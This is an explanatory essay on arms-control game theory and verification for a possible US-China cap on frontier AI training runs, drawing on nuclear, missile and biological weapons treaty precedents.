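Whatever B does, A gets more by racing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 6 if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a single round of this game. In the model, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two sides end up sabotaging each other.

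Inspections change the result by making it risky to race in secret. Suppose A signs and then cheats. If B finds out in time to respond, B starts racing too and each gets 2. Otherwise A gets 10. If q is the chance that B finds out in time, then

value of cheating = 2q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 8q

This is less than 6 whenever q is above 50%, so inspectors can make the cap worth keeping without catching every violation.

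Inspectors have to find a secret run early enough for B to respond. Suppose they have a 20% chance each month of discovering a run that takes six months, and B needs two months to respond. That leaves them four months to find it, and their chance of doing so is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Cheating is then worth about 5.3 to A, so A does better to comply. If better training methods shorten the run to four months, the inspectors have only two months and their chance falls to 36%. Cheating is then worth 7.1, even though the inspectors' monthly chance of discovering the run is still 20%.

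B also has to act on what it learns. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that the US government is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process (NIPP 2026). If B acted on only half of its discoveries, the 59% would fall to about 30% and cheating would be worthwhile.

How good the inspectors must be depends on what leaders believe about AI:

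| What leaders believe | Change to the invented numbers | Chance of timely detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| The original assumptions | None | 50% |
| A lead in AI would be decisive | Winning alone is worth 30 | 86% |
| The race is not very dangerous | Racing together is worth 5 | 80% |
| Superintelligence would also harm its builder | Winning alone is worth 5 | None, if each side expects the other to comply |

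If winning alone is worth less than mutual restraint, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a rabbit alone. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that competition in AI is more like a stag hunt than a race, because both countries gain from preventing dangerous mistakes.

Even in a stag hunt, where neither state gains by cheating a partner who complies, states need inspections, because one that holds back while the other races does worse than if it had raced too. With the numbers in the table, a state should keep the cap only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that this confidence need not come from trust if a pact sets shared warning signs and brakes that the parties can enforce.

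The leading and trailing countries may also want different things from a limit. An article in Lawfare, an American legal publication, argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is. But as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, a country that expects a small lead to become permanent has little reason to accept monitoring. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and wants Washington to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. A cap that froze the present gap would therefore suit the United States better than China, while one that let China catch up would end the American lead.

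### What inspectors learn by accident

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating cannot fully explain why states make so few arms control deals. A state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in. In the paper's model, if inspections did not harm the inspected state, two rivals could always find a deal that left both better off, however tempting it was to cheat.

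Their explanation is that inspectors also learn things they did not come to find out. Someone who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A deal therefore has to meet two conditions at once:

lowest openness that deters cheating ≤ agreed openness ≤ highest openness that is safe

In the original example, inspections must have at least a 50% chance of catching a cheat in time. If a state feels safe only with inspections that have at most a 40% chance, no agreement can satisfy both sides.

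In Iraq, for example, Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Inspections thorough enough to clear Iraq would have helped the United States overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

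Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, so a limit on aircraft would have needed inspectors. Britain refused inspectors, partly because they would have discovered how little war material it had in stock. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

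Coe and Vaynman chose conflicts that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, so the problem is clearly common. Proving that it was decisive in each conflict is harder. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks are hard to satisfy mainly because neither side will accept the inspections those hawks demand.

Daley applies the argument to a treaty under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a threshold. More evidence would reassure the other side but could expose valuable information. Better AI makes the problem worse, because software that is better at finding violations in a data centre's records is also better at working out secrets from them. The neutral data centre in the Oxford plan is meant to avoid this problem by releasing only the verdict. Coe and Vaynman agree that a third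 party could help in principle, but both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that spies could not penetrate it.

Vaynman has since written about AI with Tristan Volpe in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so mixed, and often so alike, that monitoring would intrude on both military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example by using separate hardware. This might help to control weapons, but it would not limit training.

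A cap on all large training runs avoids part of this difficulty, because inspectors don't need to determine what a model is for. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option for the 1930s, when the great powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, civilian as well as military. Such a ban might have been easy to verify from outside, but it could have damaged their economies too much.

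### How a state could leave

A government considering a cap will also want to know when it would end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined this for a cap like MIRI's that China and the NATO countries would sign. Finke compared the exit terms of agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, then graded possible conditions for raising the cap on how accurately they track the danger, how easily states could verify them, how well they respect sovereignty, and whether they have precedents.

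None of the treaties includes a test for deciding when it has achieved its purpose. Their terms for ending mostly cover early withdrawal by one country, which several allow if "extraordinary events" threaten that country's supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many members still do not recognise it.

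For AI, Finke found no condition for ending a limit that scores well on every criterion. A fixed end date is easy to verify but has nothing to do with whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness is the most accurate test, but there is no agreement on how much progress would be enough.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

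Those four months are meant to protect members from breakout by a country outside the agreement. Finke imagines an outsider that has bought enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could give notice and be free to train by the time the outsider was ready.

The notice period constrains a member much less if its chips are already installed, since a big data centre could finish a very large run in under two weeks. The member could prepare its data and software during the notice period and start training the day it ended. Its rivals could prepare too, so notice would at least give everyone an even start. A member that cheated would give no notice, and Finke assumes that members cannot switch off each other's chips, so reputation would be the main reason to comply.

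If efficiency kept improving at the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, a cap left unchanged for the five-year term would be almost 8,000 times looser by the end. Finke accepts that a compute cap would slow AI rather than stop it.

Disagreement over exit terms could hold up a treaty, but it is a weak explanation for the absence of talks, since governments have signed many agreements with imperfect exit clauses.

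### Nuclear safeguards, missile treaties and biological weapons

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter written with fellow nuclear specialist James McKeon, Panda (2026) says that people who want an "IAEA for AI" often confuse two jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, while under an arms control treaty, rivals check each other's compliance with military limits.

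International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and weapons need much higher enrichment than power stations. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out that computations leave no such physical trace. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let five nuclear powers keep their weapons while other members promised not to acquire any, whereas a cap on training would bind the leading AI powers. Politically, the missile treaties are a closer match.

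The most encouraging of these is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The missiles travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could not reliably follow. The United States first asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. In the second round of talks it proposed access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, came to think that their generals were hiding incompetence more than military secrets.

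Arms control negotiators solved the problem by having inspectors check something much narrower. AI researchers are trying to do the same by designing devices that report only whether a training run stayed below a cap. But a chip can switch from permitted work to a forbidden run within minutes, whereas a missile of a banned type stays banned until someone destroys it.

Failed talks can also lead to a partial agreement. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than the results of a technical calculation. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground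 tests.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons with no verification regime. It now has 189 parties. Russia's president Boris Yeltsin later admitted that Moscow had violated it. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence and trade secrets at risk. Governments will sometimes sign a ban they cannot check, but such a ban gives them little assurance that a determined rival is complying.

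Large training runs are easier to find than secret biological work, at least while they need so many chips.

Mauricio Baker, who later led the RAND report, concluded in a 2023 study of nuclear verification that, for AI that relies on thousands of specialised chips, states could reduce the problems of verification to a level that nuclear arms control had managed. They would first need to develop secure ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets. He also advised building an incomplete system early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly once governments wanted a deal.

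### The danger and the money

Good inspections will not persuade a government to accept a limit if it sees little danger in racing. The experts in the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about where the danger lies. Miles Brundage expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and argues that fierce competition makes developers cut corners on safety. Sarah Kreps worries more about a long, uncertain period before artificial general intelligence arrives, when governments may misjudge each other. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer, in which case a cap might prolong the most dangerous years.

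James Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI would let a country safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. He is more concerned that it could help small groups build weapons of mass destruction. If winning the AI race brings less power, countries have less reason to cheat on a cap. But if their leaders also fear the race less, the threat to resume it does less to deter cheating.

The income from AI also makes agreement harder. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) write in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to restrain costly military competition without losing valuable civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman treat weapons as a pure cost. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, so an arms deal saves both sides money. But training AI also produces things people pay for, so a cap would cost both sides some income. Coe and Vaynman's result that rivals can always agree when inspections are harmless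 may therefore not hold for AI.

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher, who worked on MIRI's treaty, made a very rough guess that the AI industry is about 30 times the size of the industries in earlier precedents. He also argued that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too. A leader who believed this would prefer to hold back as long as rivals did the same, as in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, but a leader who expected to control the system would not.

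Companies are also racing each other. The heads of rival AI companies have called for restraint, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* warns that their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

In a poll quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly, so public enthusiasm does not explain why the United States has not acted. But people dislike the pace of AI for many reasons, including electricity use and lost jobs, and addressing most of these concerns would not require a treaty with China.

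### Better checks or stronger political will

Supporters of verification research hope better technology will make a deal possible. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for faster development of verification technology so that parties who distrust each other can reach agreements. Daley doubts this will work, because verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political and expect the same for AI.

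The Cold War offers evidence that both monitoring technology and political choices matter. According to Coe and Vaynman, talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but better satellites made a similar agreement possible in 1972. The 1987 missile treaty depended more on political choices. Leaders accepted narrower inspections and decided these were less risky than they had feared.

For AI, the lack of political will is a more immediate cause than the difficulty of verification, as Scher and colleagues admit about their own treaty. No talks on a cap appear to have begun, so none could collapse over inspections, as the 1963 talks on nuclear tests partly did. Still, a government may not bother to propose a limit that it thinks nobody could check. It also has little reason to pay for verification research while a deal seems remote. By contrast, armies and intelligence agencies wanted spy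 satellites during the Cold War whether or not they would be used to verify a treaty.

A serious accident may do less to change leaders' minds than many people expect. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that Cold War false alarms made governments much more open to arms control. The Hugging Face incident fits his view so far, since it led to urgent speeches and requests for better reporting but no proposal for a cap. According to the summary of Vaynman's 2026 book in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can make arms control possible. Such openings are hard to predict, which is a good reason to develop verification technology beforehand.

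Supporters of a limit also reject the idea that competition makes restraint irrational. In November 2026, Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026), adds that states can constrain frontier development in ways they can verify, report and audit.

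Whether restraint is rational depends heavily on how well it can be verified. In the invented example, restraint is rational only if inspectors have a better than even chance of catching a cheat in time. If leaders expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage, that chance must be much higher. Martin and Kelly's conclusion is therefore plausible if the checks work and leaders take the danger seriously, but it does not follow from rivalry alone.

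Panda and McKeon recommend starting the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification experts. Nuclear arms control offers a good precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but it did not enter into force until 1990, largely because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. In 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a blast at its own test site. Leaders had to approve the experiment, so some political will came first, but the measurements helped settle the disagreement.
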